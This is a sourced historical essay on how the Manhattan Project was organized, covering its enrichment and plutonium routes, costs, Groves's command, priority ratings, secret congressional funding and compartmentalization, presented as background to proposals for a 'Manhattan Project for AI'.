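# How the Manhattan Project was organized, and the "Manhattan Project for AI" analogy

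## What the Manhattan Project was

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs, with British help, during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from the summer of 1942 through the Manhattan Engineer District, a branch of the Army Corps of Engineers. By August 1945 it had produced three bombs. The Army exploded one in a test in New Mexico, and American aircraft dropped the other two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Since 2024 a congressional commission, AI researchers and US officials have named the project as the model for a government effort in advanced artificial intelligence. They mostly want to borrow its organization, and the physics determined much of that organization.

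### Why a bomb needed a new industry

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and a couple more neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, they start a chain reaction. A nuclear reactor keeps the reaction steady, while a bomb lets it grow out of control. That growth requires a "critical mass" of fuel, meaning enough material, packed closely enough, that the neutrons hit other nuclei before they escape.

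Natural uranium cannot do this because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, an isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic weight) that cannot keep a chain reaction going. Uranium-235 can, but Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history, that only about one uranium atom in 140 is of this isotope. Bomb makers therefore have to enrich uranium, raising the share of uranium-235 far above its natural 0.7 percent. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so no reagent can separate them. They differ only in weight, by three neutrons, so any separation has to use physical methods that exploit this small difference.

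Physicists could already separate uranium-235 in 1940, but only in tiny amounts. They used a mass spectrometer, which sends a stream of charged atoms through a magnetic field that bends the paths of the lighter ones slightly more. Gosling reports that a single 1940 spectrometer would have taken 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235. According to *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (Wellerstein, 2025), the Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of uranium, about 80 percent of it uranium-235. One spectrometer would have needed more than a billion years to collect that much uranium-235.

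Plutonium offered a second route. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 over a few days. Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium at Berkeley in February 1941, and by May he had shown that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to fission. A reactor running on natural uranium could therefore make bomb fuel from the isotope that enrichment discards, and because plutonium is a different element, chemists could dissolve the used fuel and extract it. This looked cheaper and simpler than enrichment, but it required reactors of a kind nobody had built and a chemical plant for fuel so radioactive that operators had to handle it largely by remote control. A ton of uranium fuel yielded 225 grams of plutonium, according to Alex Wellerstein's general history of the project. One bomb core took 6.2 kilograms, which at that yield required about 28 tons of fuel.

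The supply of fuel also set the calendar. Wellerstein's 2025 reconstruction, from declassified production records, shows the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, shipping some 50 to 60 grams of enriched uranium a day in October 1944 and about 340 a day by the following July. The running total stood at 26 kilograms on 4 March 1945. On 17 July it reached 64.3, which was one bomb's worth with almost nothing to spare, and Wellerstein estimates that a second uranium bomb would have had to wait until mid-September. However early the designers had finished that weapon, nobody could have loaded it before the middle of July. Plutonium came a little faster relative to need: roughly 16 kilograms had reached the design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, by 18 July, enough for two cores and part of a third. (He read the plutonium figures off graphs by counting pixels, so they are approximate.)

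### From fission to the two bombings

The main dates run as follows.

- December 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, refugees from Nazism, work out what has happened.
- October 1939: prompted by a letter from Albert Einstein, President Franklin Roosevelt sets up a Uranium Committee. The first federal money, in February 1940, is $6,000.
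- 28 June 1941: Roosevelt creates the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency under Vannevar Bush, which takes charge of the uranium work.
- July 1941: Bush sees a draft of the British MAUD Committee's report, which argues that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years.
- May 1942: a program review finds no front runner among the possible routes and recommends pushing three methods of enrichment and the reactor together, as the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices* recounts.
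- 13 August 1942: the Army establishes the Manhattan Engineer District by general order, a date given in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Begins* (2014).
- 17 September 1942: the Army appoints Leslie Groves, the engineer who had supervised the construction of the Pentagon, to head the whole effort.
- December 1942: Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago achieves the first controlled chain reaction, and Roosevelt gives his final authorization to build the bomb.
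- 16 July 1945: the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert, explodes a plutonium bomb with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT.
- 6 and 9 August 1945: the United States drops a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Japan surrenders within days.

A little under three years passed between Groves's appointment and the bombing of Nagasaki. This is the figure people usually quote, and Wellerstein says it is still the world record for a nuclear weapons production program. He uses the name "Manhattan Project" only for the production effort that began in late 1942. He separates it from the earlier research because officials sometimes found it convenient to stress the continuity between the two, since fear of a German bomb justified the beginning of the work more easily than the end.

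That definition is sensible, but it leaves out almost four years of earlier work. In that time researchers learned which isotope of uranium mattered, discovered plutonium, and tried four ways of enriching uranium on a small scale. For a good while they were also unconvinced that a bomb was practical. Two National Academy of Sciences reviews in 1941 disappointed Bush; the May review estimated that a bomb would not be possible before 1945, and the July review gave no assurance of immediate applications. The MAUD report did more to change minds in Washington than either review. Even then, in October 1941, Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible on research and development but to come back to him before starting production.

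Wellerstein estimates that the government spent around $15 million in total on fission research from 1939 to 1941, an amount the Army spent every six days on average in 1944. So the project's three years were the time it took to go from a plausible answer on paper to a working weapon, with nearly unlimited means. The bomb took six years and eight months from the discovery of fission. But the science was far from finished when Groves took over. Nobody had yet run a chain reaction, and the only plutonium was in small samples made with particle accelerators.

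### Sites, money and people

The project operated at several hundred places, including more than two dozen universities. Columbia University did much of the early research on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through a porous barrier. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley developed electromagnetic separation, which used an enormously enlarged version of the mass spectrometer. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago worked on reactors and plutonium. Production and bomb design then went to three sites that the government built up from almost nothing. The costs in the table come from *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). They are in 1945 dollars and cover spending through the end of 1945.

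| Site | Task | Operator | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (whole site) | Enriched uranium | Several contractors | $1,188 million | 63% |
| K-25 plant, at Oak Ridge | Gaseous diffusion | Union Carbide and Carbon | $512 million | 27% |
| Y-12 plant, at Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic separation | Tennessee Eastman | $478 million | 25% |
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium | DuPont | $390 million | 21% |
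| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Bomb design and assembly | University of California | $74 million | 4% |
| Everything else | Raw materials, research, heavy water, overhead | Many | $237 million | 13% |
| Total | | | $1,890 million | |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that made the fuel, took more than 80 percent of the money. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, took 4 percent. In a second breakdown, which Wellerstein draws from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission (the civilian agency that inherited the project in 1947), 73 percent of the total went to "plant" and the rest to "operations". The history does not define the terms, but Wellerstein guesses that "plant" covers construction and other one-off costs, which seems right. On that reading, the country paid mainly for a system of factories, and the first three bombs were its early output. J. Robert Oppenheimer,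 who directed Los Alamos, made a similar point when he told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". The project is popularly seen as the work of physicists partly because of secrecy. The physics was the easiest part to declassify, so the first official account focused on it and left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering.

Other sources give different totals. Stine's 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, gives $2.2 billion because it counts spending through 1946. The conversion to modern dollars makes a bigger difference. Stine uses the price index for gross domestic product (GDP) and gets $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Wellerstein starts from a smaller sum but gets $30 billion in 2012 dollars, because he uses an index of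 production-line labor costs, reasoning that most of the work was construction. Either way, the project cost far more than the $400 million estimate that Bush and his deputy James Conant gave Roosevelt in 1942 when they recommended an all-out effort.

Stine puts the project's cost at 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal spending in its peak year. Her table gives that year as 1946, which is hard to reconcile with Wellerstein's account, in which monthly spending peaked around 1944. The GDP percentage still looks sound, because Wellerstein's average of $2.5 million a day for 1944 comes to about $900 million for the year, or 0.4 percent of US output of just over $220 billion.

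The project's small share of GDP understates its demand for particular resources. Wellerstein estimates that in 1943 it used about half of the Army's construction labor, and that Oak Ridge alone used around 1 percent of the country's electric power. At its peak, the project had over 125,000 people on its direct payroll. Because turnover was high, some 500,000 Americans worked on it in all, nearly 1 percent of the civilian labor force. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* also gives a total of more than 500,000 over five years. Los Alamos had just over 2,500 workers at the end of the war.

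### "A Manhattan Project for X"

In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, a 2013 essay from the Federation of American Scientists, Wellerstein searched Google's corpus of digitized books for "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project" and found that both phrases were rare during the Cold War and became more common only after the Soviet Union fell. By 2013, news alerts were sending him a new call for such a project almost every week, on subjects including cancer, cybersecurity, thorium reactors, nutritional supplements, and protecting Manhattan from the sea. He points out that nobody could have made such a call for the original, because project security would have silenced them. In Congress, a January 2009 bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence listed seven technical aims, from biofuels to nuclear fusion. It failed that June by 172 votes to 256 when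 its supporters offered it as an amendment. Stine, writing within days of the vote, thought energy a poor fit for the model, because the wartime project had one goal and one customer, the government, whereas energy research had several conflicting goals and depended on private buyers. Her objection is more useful than a general complaint about the cliché because she compares specific features of the original with the new case. Applying the same test to AI means asking which features of the wartime organization produced a bomb in three years, and which of those features the AI proposals adopt.

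## Groves and the authority to decide

The Army's first three months in charge of the bomb project, before it appointed Groves, went badly. Colonel James Marshall, the engineer who took the job in June 1942, had to plan factories for processes that existed only in the laboratory, and to build them with steel and other materials that other war programs also wanted. He and his deputy, Kenneth Nichols, found a suitable site near Knoxville, Tennessee. The scientists wanted to buy it at once, but the two officers waited because, as Seidel explains in *Groves takes command*, they did not know how large it had to be. According to the Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED*, the Army had no way to settle disagreements with the S-1 Committee, the OSRD group that directed the uranium research.

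On 17 September the Army ordered Groves to "take complete charge of the entire project", draw up plans for its organization, construction, operation and security, and "after approval" put them into effect. His biographer, Robert S. Norris, quotes the order in *Leslie R. Groves, West Point, and the Atomic Bomb*. Because Groves's plans needed approval, how fast he could move depended a good deal on who had to give it and how long they took.

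### The chain of command

| Level | Who | Role |
|---|---|---|
| President | Franklin Roosevelt | Authorized the program and set its standing against other war work |
| Top Policy Group | Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, with Bush and Conant | Broad policy |
| Military Policy Committee | Bush as chairman (Conant his alternate), Rear Admiral William Purnell, Major General Wilhelm Styer | Supervised Groves; settled which plants to build and on what scale |
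| Executive head | Groves | Sites, contractors, security, schedule |
| Chief aide | Nichols | Groves's troubleshooter throughout the war |
| Manhattan Engineer District | James Marshall, at first, as district engineer | Administration of the work |
| Area offices | Army engineers at the sites and in manufacturing cities | Local supervision and supply |

The Top Policy Group, at the head of this structure, predated Groves's appointment. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* describes a meeting on 16 December 1941, nine days after Pearl Harbor, at which the group approved Bush's plans for reorganizing the research. But its members were running the war and could not supervise a construction program from week to week, so Bush used Stimson's authority to set up the Military Policy Committee on 23 September 1942. He also hoped the committee would give scientists better access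 to decisions.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Military Policy Committee*, Stimson proposed a committee of seven or nine members, but Groves objected. He wanted three because he could keep three people well informed. Groves needed the committee's approval and attended its meetings, but it is less clear whether he was a member. A local history by Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant, names him as the Army's member, while according to the encyclopedia entry, Stimson later gave the Army's seat to Styer. Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, lists both men and describes Groves as being "in executive charge of the work".

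By Gosling's account, the Military Policy Committee met on 12 November 1942 to compare the production methods. On 10 December the Military Policy Committee (1942) told Groves to arrange for a gaseous diffusion plant of 4,600 units, ordered the Chicago reactor method carried forward "full blast", and set 500 tanks as the basis for the electromagnetic plant. It named Kellogg as the engineering firm for the diffusion plant and left the choice of an operator for later. Six weeks later Groves (1943), in *Military Policy Committee Meeting*, reported to just two people, Conant and Purnell, that he had already arranged contracts with Kellogg and with operators for the diffusion and electromagnetic plants. Two short sets of minutes are thin evidence for how a committee worked over three years, but in this case the committee decided what to build and roughly how big, and Groves found the companies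 and told the members afterwards.

Questions that had to go to the President were also settled quickly. A draft memorandum to Roosevelt was discussed at the meeting on 10 December. Bush sent the finished report to Wallace, Stimson and General Marshall on 15 December, with a request for the highest priority on materials, equipment and personnel. By 26 December, sixteen days after the meeting, Roosevelt had issued a directive to that effect.

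### The first week

Seidel writes that Groves had hoped for a command overseas, objected to the appointment, and thought the project had little chance of succeeding. The day he was appointed, he and Nichols went to see Bush, who had not heard about the change and did not take to Groves. Bush doubted that this unknown colonel had the rank or the tact for the work, and wrote, "I fear we are in the soup!" He then asked several senior people at the War Department about Groves, and their support partly reassured him.

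Y-12's *General Groves takes charge* describes the week day by day. On 18 September Groves sent Nichols to see Edgar Sengier, the head of a Belgian mining company, who had brought 1,200 tons of uranium ore from the Congo to the United States. Sengier reportedly said he had been waiting for the visit. Nichols agreed to buy all of the ore, along with what Sengier still had in the Congo. On 19 September Groves visited Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, the agency that controlled American industry during the war, and obtained the power to use the top priority rating. The same day he signed an order to buy some 60,000 acres in Tennessee, which he had not yet visited. On 23 September, now a brigadier general, he attended the meeting in Stimson's office about the new committee, left early to catch a train, and met James Marshall at a railroad stop called Elza to inspect the land, which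 he found acceptable.

According to Seidel, the Army thought Groves needed the promotion to general to deal with the senior scientists, several of whom had Nobel Prizes and none of whom had any particular reason to defer to a colonel from the construction branch.

Other people had done most of the preparation for Groves's first decisions, so Y-12's local historian gives him too much credit in concluding that he fixed all the major problems holding up the project within a few days. The timeline in the American Institute of Physics's *Manhattan Project* shows that in June 1942 the Tennessee Valley was a strong candidate for the production site and the engineering firm Stone and Webster had already been chosen as the main contractor. Marshall's staff had visited the Tennessee site several times. Sengier's ore was in the United States, still unsold. The Army's official history (Office of the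 Chief of Military History, 1985) covers the priority rating, the materials and the choice of site in the chapter before Groves takes command. Popular accounts tend to date such things later than they happened. Seidel, for instance, has Groves renaming the project the Manhattan District, although the Army had established the district under that name five weeks before it appointed him.

Groves committed to the site without the information that Marshall had been waiting for. Nobody knew in September how much land the plants would need, or even which plants would go there. In December Bush was still reporting that the plutonium plant might have to go somewhere more isolated, for the safety of the people living nearby, and it eventually went to Hanford. So Marshall's doubts about the site were reasonable. But Groves seems to have seen at once that a wrong guess about acreage would cost little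 compared with factories priced in the hundreds of millions, and that construction could not start until the Army owned some land.

### What Nelson gave him

In the best-known episode of the week, Groves met with Nelson. According to Seidel, Groves asked for the highest priority rating and Nelson refused. Groves said he would have to tell the President that the project must be canceled because the War Production Board would not support it. Nelson gave in, and the project got top priority. Y-12's version adds that Groves had written the letter himself and only needed Nelson's signature. The threat also appears in a condensed version of Groves's memoir on the website Book Summaries, so the story has at least some basis in his own recollection.

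The ratings decided whose orders a factory filled first. The War Production Board required manufacturers to accept rated orders and schedule them by rating. AAA was the highest, followed by AA-1, AA-2X and AA-3. (The top federal rating today is DX.) The priorities volume of the Manhattan District's official history (1947) contains wartime correspondence that shows which ratings the project held.

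| Date | Rating of the whole project | Power to rate single orders |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 1942 | AA-3 | |
| 26 September 1942 | | AAA |
| 12 February 1943 | | AA-1 and AA-2X |
| 22 March 1943 | AA-2X | |
| 1 July 1944 | AA-1 | |

The project as a whole never had an AAA rating. Writing to Groves on 19 September, the date popularly given for the rating, Nelson instead endorsed a "prompt delegation of power". The district engineer could assign AAA, or a lower rating if that would do, to items he could not otherwise get in time. A week later the Army's supply command put this into effect with conditions. The district had to report and justify each use within 24 hours, and it had to take care not to hold up landing craft or aircraft. It could not use AA-1 or AA-2, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had barred those ratings for construction projects.

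This left a gap, which Groves described in a memorandum of 7 February 1943. The project still carried an AA-3 rating nearly five months after the meeting with Nelson. Groves was negotiating with General Electric for about $5 million of equipment, and more than 80 percent of the orders at the five plants concerned were rated AA-1. General Electric could not schedule the work with an AA-3 rating. An AA-1 rating would have been enough, but Groves had no power to assign one, so he had to use AAA for a large part of the order, which put it ahead of everyone else's. The Army gave him the intermediate ratings five days after the memorandum.

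The low overall rating was partly deliberate. Nearly every war construction project in 1942 was rated AA-3, so a project with that rating attracted no attention. According to the Manhattan District, officials also judged that the whole project did not need an AAA rating as long as it could get the critical items some other way. The overall rating rose in 1943 and 1944 because the ratings of other construction projects had risen.

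Between October 1942 and March 1946 the district issued AAA certificates for a little over $77 million of goods, about 4 percent of the project's cost. Much of the rest went on wages and other things that needed no rating, so the certificates must have covered a larger share of equipment spending. Even so, from October 1944 through February 1945 the project accounted for 41 percent of the value of AAA ratings in the district's comparison with other military and government users, while the rest of the Army accounted for 23 percent.

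Even an AAA rating did not guarantee delivery. By 1944 the Thordarson Electric Company in Chicago held more than 100 AAA orders from different parts of the Manhattan Project, and the contractors and officers behind them each insisted that their own job was the most important in the war. The company could not use the rating to choose between them, so the district scheduled virtually all of the plant's output for about a year. At an Allis-Chalmers plant making blowers for Oak Ridge, AAA ratings and a frozen production schedule both failed to fix the delays, and in August 1944 the War Production Board ordered the transfer of about 300 machinists from other work. The project relied heavily on such direct orders to particular manufacturers, and the Manhattan District calls itself their greatest single beneficiary in the war effort. It also admits that its contractors and scientists, who knew their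 work was the country's top priority, placed countless last-minute orders and expected someone to find the goods.

The popular story therefore has the right date but is wrong about what Groves obtained. The sources used here contain no independent record of the threat itself. James Conant told Groueff in 1965 that getting the AAA rating had been one of the project's turning points, but the transcript, *Interview with Dr. James Conant*, opens with Conant saying that he doesn't remember anything about it. If Groves did threaten to have the project canceled, official policy soon came close to the same position. In his December report, Bush warned Wallace, Stimson and General Marshall that without the highest priorities, the accumulated delays might make it inadvisable to continue the project for use in the war.

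The visit to Nelson did not settle the matter, and Roosevelt had to repeat his instruction in December. In January 1944 Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, wrote to Nelson that publicity for landing craft and high-octane gasoline was starting to slow the project, and reminded him of what he had agreed to in September 1942. By May 1945 the War Production Board had reserved the top band of its labor allocation list for the Manhattan District and certain aircraft carriers, and the carriers had to wait when the two conflicted.

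### Land, contracts and a small office

The law let Groves move just as quickly on land. The Constitution allows the federal government to take private property for public use if it pays for it. The Second War Powers Act, which Congress passed in March 1942, let the government occupy land as soon as it had filed a condemnation case in court. Owners could dispute the price afterwards, but they could not delay the work by doing so. At the Tennessee site whole communities had to leave, including Wheat, Robertsville, Scarboro and New Hope. According to Y-12's history, the people of New Hope left between Groves's visit in late September and December 1942. George Anderson's family gave up a 300-acre farm, which a daughter had photographed. By 1 February 1943 workers were starting on the first building of the electromagnetic plant in the same valley.

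Contracts were a similar case. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 let the President free war agencies from the ordinary rules on government contracts, so the Army could pick a company and negotiate with it instead of advertising for bids. Bids would have meant little for a plant that nobody had designed yet.

Bush's December report asked Roosevelt to let the government cover contractors against any loss from the work. The project had $85 million available from construction funds under the Chief of Engineers, and Bush asked that the Chief be allowed to sign contracts for more money than he had. Without that permission, Groves would have had to wait for an appropriation before placing many of his largest orders. Congress would supply another $315 million in 1943, though few of its members knew what it was for.

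Groves's headquarters had two rooms and fewer than a dozen staff, according to Book Summaries' summary of his memoir. The Department of Energy writes that he moved the district's headquarters from New York to Washington, but according to the district's own history, the district office stayed in New York until it moved to Oak Ridge in the late summer of 1943. Presumably the Washington office was only Groves's own.

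Groves's headquarters could stay small because so many people elsewhere did the work. The Manhattan District lists seventeen areas, from Boston to Los Angeles, that had someone assigned to expedite supplies. The District also ran a liaison office in Washington, which opened a month before Groves was appointed and answered to him on policy and special problems. Only that office could approve an AAA priority rating. From April 1943 it kept a branch next door to the War Production Board's special ratings staff, who usually approved its requests for direct orders within a few hours.

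In early 1944 the laboratory at Los Alamos wanted seventy machine tools immediately, but manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The liaison officers heard that Brewster Aeronautical, an aircraft factory on Long Island, was losing its contracts. They posted an officer inside the plant to stop anyone else from removing the tools, parked Army trucks outside, and bargained with the Navy and other claimants until they had all seventy. Groves does not appear in the district's account of this. He had picked or inherited able people and left the work to them.

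### How much was Groves?

Norris calls Groves indispensable and argues that without him the project might have failed and would certainly have taken longer. The best evidence for this is Groves's previous job. As deputy chief of construction, he was responsible for all the Army's building inside the United States, which in July 1942 employed a million men and cost $720 million a month. The bomb project's entire budget would have covered less than three months of that spending. He knew how the wartime boards allocated materials, and he knew the executives and engineers of the big firms personally because he had been hiring them.

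Norris also points to Groves's judgment. A few weeks after taking over, Groves asked the Chicago scientists how much uranium or plutonium a bomb would need, and they said their estimate might be off by a factor of ten either way. This horrified him, because the answer determined the size of the factories. He kept pressing for a better number but went on planning without one. Norris thinks luck might explain two or three good decisions under such conditions, but not three years of them. That seems broadly fair, although a biographer who knows that the bombs worked will find it easy to see good judgment in the choices that led to them.

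It is hard to tell how the project would have gone without Groves, because the only comparison is James Marshall, who held the job before him. Marshall made little progress in three months with the same President, war powers and scientists, but he lacked three things that Groves acquired within ten days of his appointment in September 1942: a small committee above him to settle disputes with the scientists, a general's star, and the power to put an AAA rating on an order. Groves pushed for some of these himself, but others had to grant them, and Bush had already spent more than a year winning over the people who could. In June 1942, three months before anyone asked Groves to take over, Roosevelt had approved a report recommending the highest priority for whichever plants proved most promising.

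Even Groves's threat to go to the President, if he made it, could only frighten Nelson if Roosevelt was likely to take Groves's side. Roosevelt had personally directed that the bomb should come before every other war program, and Nelson presumably had some idea of this. Marshall had the same backing all summer but could not get the materials he needed. Groves was willing to use it two days after his appointment, on a specific request that Nelson could grant with a signature.

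Groves probably saved the project months, mostly by refusing to wait for information that was not coming. He would have saved much less time without the President, the statutes and the committee behind him. The Army kept Marshall on as district engineer, so it does not seem to have considered him incompetent. The Department of Energy's historians think his caution proved useful in later decisions, once someone above him could overrule it.

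## Secret budgets and divided knowledge

The Military Policy Committee could decide the size of a factory in one meeting, but only Congress could approve the money, and Congress normally debates spending in public. The War Department avoided that debate by funding the bomb from budgets that members had other reasons to approve.

Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) names two of these budgets: the ordinary appropriation for the Corps of Engineers and a fund called "Expediting Production", which Patterson supervised as Under Secretary. When department officials asked for more money, they sometimes told the House subcommittee on military appropriations, in secret session, that the requests were so large because of the project. They described the project only "in a general way".

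This worked while the project was small compared with the Army's other construction. But in early 1944, project leaders estimated that they would need at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning in July, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's history *Security and the Manhattan Project*. They did not think they could get that much without telling somebody in Congress what it was for. Roosevelt directed Stimson, Bush and George Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

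| Date | Members of Congress | What the War Department told them |
|---|---|---|
| June 1943 | Senator Harry Truman | To leave a site in Washington state out of his investigations |
| 18 February 1944 | House leaders Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Joseph Martin | The project's history and cost, the bomb's likely power, and its place in strategy |
| June 1944 | Senators Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges | The same |
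| February 1945 | House Deficiencies Subcommittee | That a most secret project had cost $1.2 billion so far |
| 24 February 1945 | Representatives John Taber, Richard Wigglesworth and Albert Engel | A general account that left out what the project was making |
| May 1945 | Five members of the House Appropriations Committee | A two-day guided visit to Oak Ridge |

By the end of 1944 the department had briefed seven of the 531 members of Congress on the bomb, and those seven then did much of the work of hiding it. The House leaders promised to find a way to handle the money in committee without disclosing its purpose, and the senators promised to prevent public discussion. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the journalist Catie Edmondson, puts the sum that Congress authorized in 1944 at $800 million and recounts how Rayburn silenced a reporter.

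### Truman and Engel

Truman ran a committee that looked for waste and favoritism in war contracts. The Senate created it unanimously on 1 March 1941, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, after he warned against spreading defense money in a way that enriched big firms and ruined small ones. In June 1943 the committee began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was preparing to build Hanford. Groves had Stimson ask Truman to drop the matter, and Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. According to the Department of Energy, Truman did not realize he had come across the bomb project.

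Patterson recalls, without giving a date, that the committee later "made up its mind" to visit Pasco and that the War Department refused. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves said that Truman came to the presidency knowing nothing about the project, and he blamed Roosevelt for this. Groves probably overstates Truman's ignorance a little, because in July 1943 Truman had written to a friend, the judge Lewis Schwellenbach, that the plant near Pasco was for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion.

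Engel, a Michigan congressman on the military appropriations subcommittee, was harder to put off. He had tried to visit the project about a year earlier to check stories of waste, but Patterson had talked him out of it. When the Expediting Production fund ran short in February 1945, Patterson asked the Deficiencies Subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into it. He gave the $1.2 billion figure but declined to answer several further questions. Engel objected to the request, although the subcommittee did not.

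Patterson and Groves met Engel on 24 February in Taber's office. By his own account, Patterson told the three congressmen that he did not know what the project was, although he supervised one of the funds that paid for it. He may have said this to cut off questions. He also rebuked Engel for dictating a letter about the project to a stenographer. Engel answered that he had a duty to find out what the department was buying with public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Much of the conversation concerned land, housing and roads. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendly, suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of those costs, and Patterson recommended doing so before the House debated the money that Wednesday.

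Engel gave up his objection after Stimson and Taber promised him a visit to some "outside installations". By May the department had gone further, and Truman, now President, approved a trip to Oak Ridge. Groves and Nichols showed Engel and four colleagues around for two days, and the visitors left convinced that the government had spent the money well. No group of senators made a similar visit until after Japan surrendered.

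The rough cost sheet and the guided tour seem to have been the closest Congress came to auditing the project during the war, and both came late. The $1.2 billion that Patterson reported in February 1945 was nearly two-thirds of what the project would spend by the end of that year, and Oak Ridge had already been shipping enriched uranium for months. The visitors could judge whether the Army had wasted money on housing, but it was too late for them to have much influence on which plants it built.

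### Need to know

Groves said that he applied compartmentalization "to everyone, including members of the Executive Department, military personnel and members of Congress". Under the Manhattan District's regulations, people could receive only the classified information their jobs required. Managers were also to organize employees into small teams, each on its own part of the work, and to stop them from inspecting or discussing other teams' work.

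The civilian committee that took over uranium research in June 1940 required strict compartmentalization, and OSRD kept the practice, mostly in laboratories. The Army then extended it to nearly everything, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. Engineers divided up blueprints so that no one person saw much of a plant. Suppliers had to make an item in one place and assemble it in another. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several firms so that nobody could guess the use from the quantity. At the electromagnetic plant, officials gave the workers a plausible but false explanation of what they were making. Early internal records often left out plutonium and the bomb altogether, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*.

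Scientists at different sites needed written permission to talk to each other. In June 1943 Groves met with Oppenheimer and with Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, to settle what information the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could share. Their agreement allowed only information that would help the work at both places, and it named the people who could exchange it. It excluded information about production reactors, weapons and schedules. Oppenheimer or one designated group leader had to travel to Chicago to discuss the most sensitive questions.

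John Lansdale, a lawyer turned Army officer, built much of the enforcement. He ran a counterintelligence group from the Pentagon under the cover name of another office, and in practice answered to Groves. By the later years of the war, the district had eleven branch intelligence offices around the country. Its agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers, and it supplied bodyguards for Oppenheimer, Compton, Lawrence and Fermi. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) refers to more than 1,500 leaks. Most of the leaks that agents investigated came from carelessness or ignorance, and the investigations found only about a hundred instances of possible espionage.

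Groves set security concerns aside when they got in the way of building the bomb. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer on the West Coast, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-backed causes, and his wife and brother had been party members. In July Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "without delay, irrespective of the information which you have". He later wrote that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer, and that the overriding consideration in such decisions was finishing the bomb.

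### What it cost the scientists

The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, saying that the compartmentalization policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". In December 1942 Compton suggested letting more senior people work outside the compartments. Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, worried that the agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos was too restrictive. British scientists who arrived in late 1942 thought the existing restrictions made efficient work impossible, then learned that Groves planned more. They also found the Americans using the policy as an excuse to withhold information from Britain.

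Leo Szilard, one of the refugee physicists who had first pressed for American work on the bomb, made the largest claim, telling a congressional committee after the war that without compartmentalization the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said the relevant facts were split among people in different compartments, so nobody realized that enough uranium-235 could be produced. But the program's leaders had accepted that enough could be produced by the end of 1941, before the Army took over, so if Szilard was right, the civilian agencies were at fault. His figure also holds only if the government would have built the factories as soon as the scientists were convinced, which seems optimistic for 1940 or 1941. On another occasion, Szilard complained that compartmentalization was not very successful, since significant matters leaked through anyway.

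Groves believed the policy made people work faster because it made them "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. That is plausible for someone watching dials at Oak Ridge, but much less so for researchers, who often do not know what they need until a colleague mentions it. James Franck, a Nobel laureate at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but he thought the secrecy had wasted talent and lost precious time. Los Alamos was a partial exception, because Oppenheimer let its scientists talk fairly freely among themselves.

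### Uranium in water

At Oak Ridge the rule nearly caused a fatal accident. Uranium-235's critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction, depends heavily on its surroundings. It is roughly 50 kilograms for a bare ball of the metal, but can be less than a kilogram if the uranium is dissolved in the right volume of water. Hydrogen in the water slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235. A chain reaction in the solution would not explode like a bomb, but it would release a burst of radiation that could kill anyone nearby.

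Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, told the story in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge, saw workers moving large containers of uranium solution, and asked whether they meant to handle the enriched material in the same way. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb would take, and they assumed the plant was safe because it would never have that much in one place. Nobody had told them about slow neutrons. Los Alamos calculated safe quantities, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to deliver them. If the officers did not want the plant's staff to know the physics, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew it. The officers agreed, Feynman explained how neutrons behave, and the engineers changed their plans.

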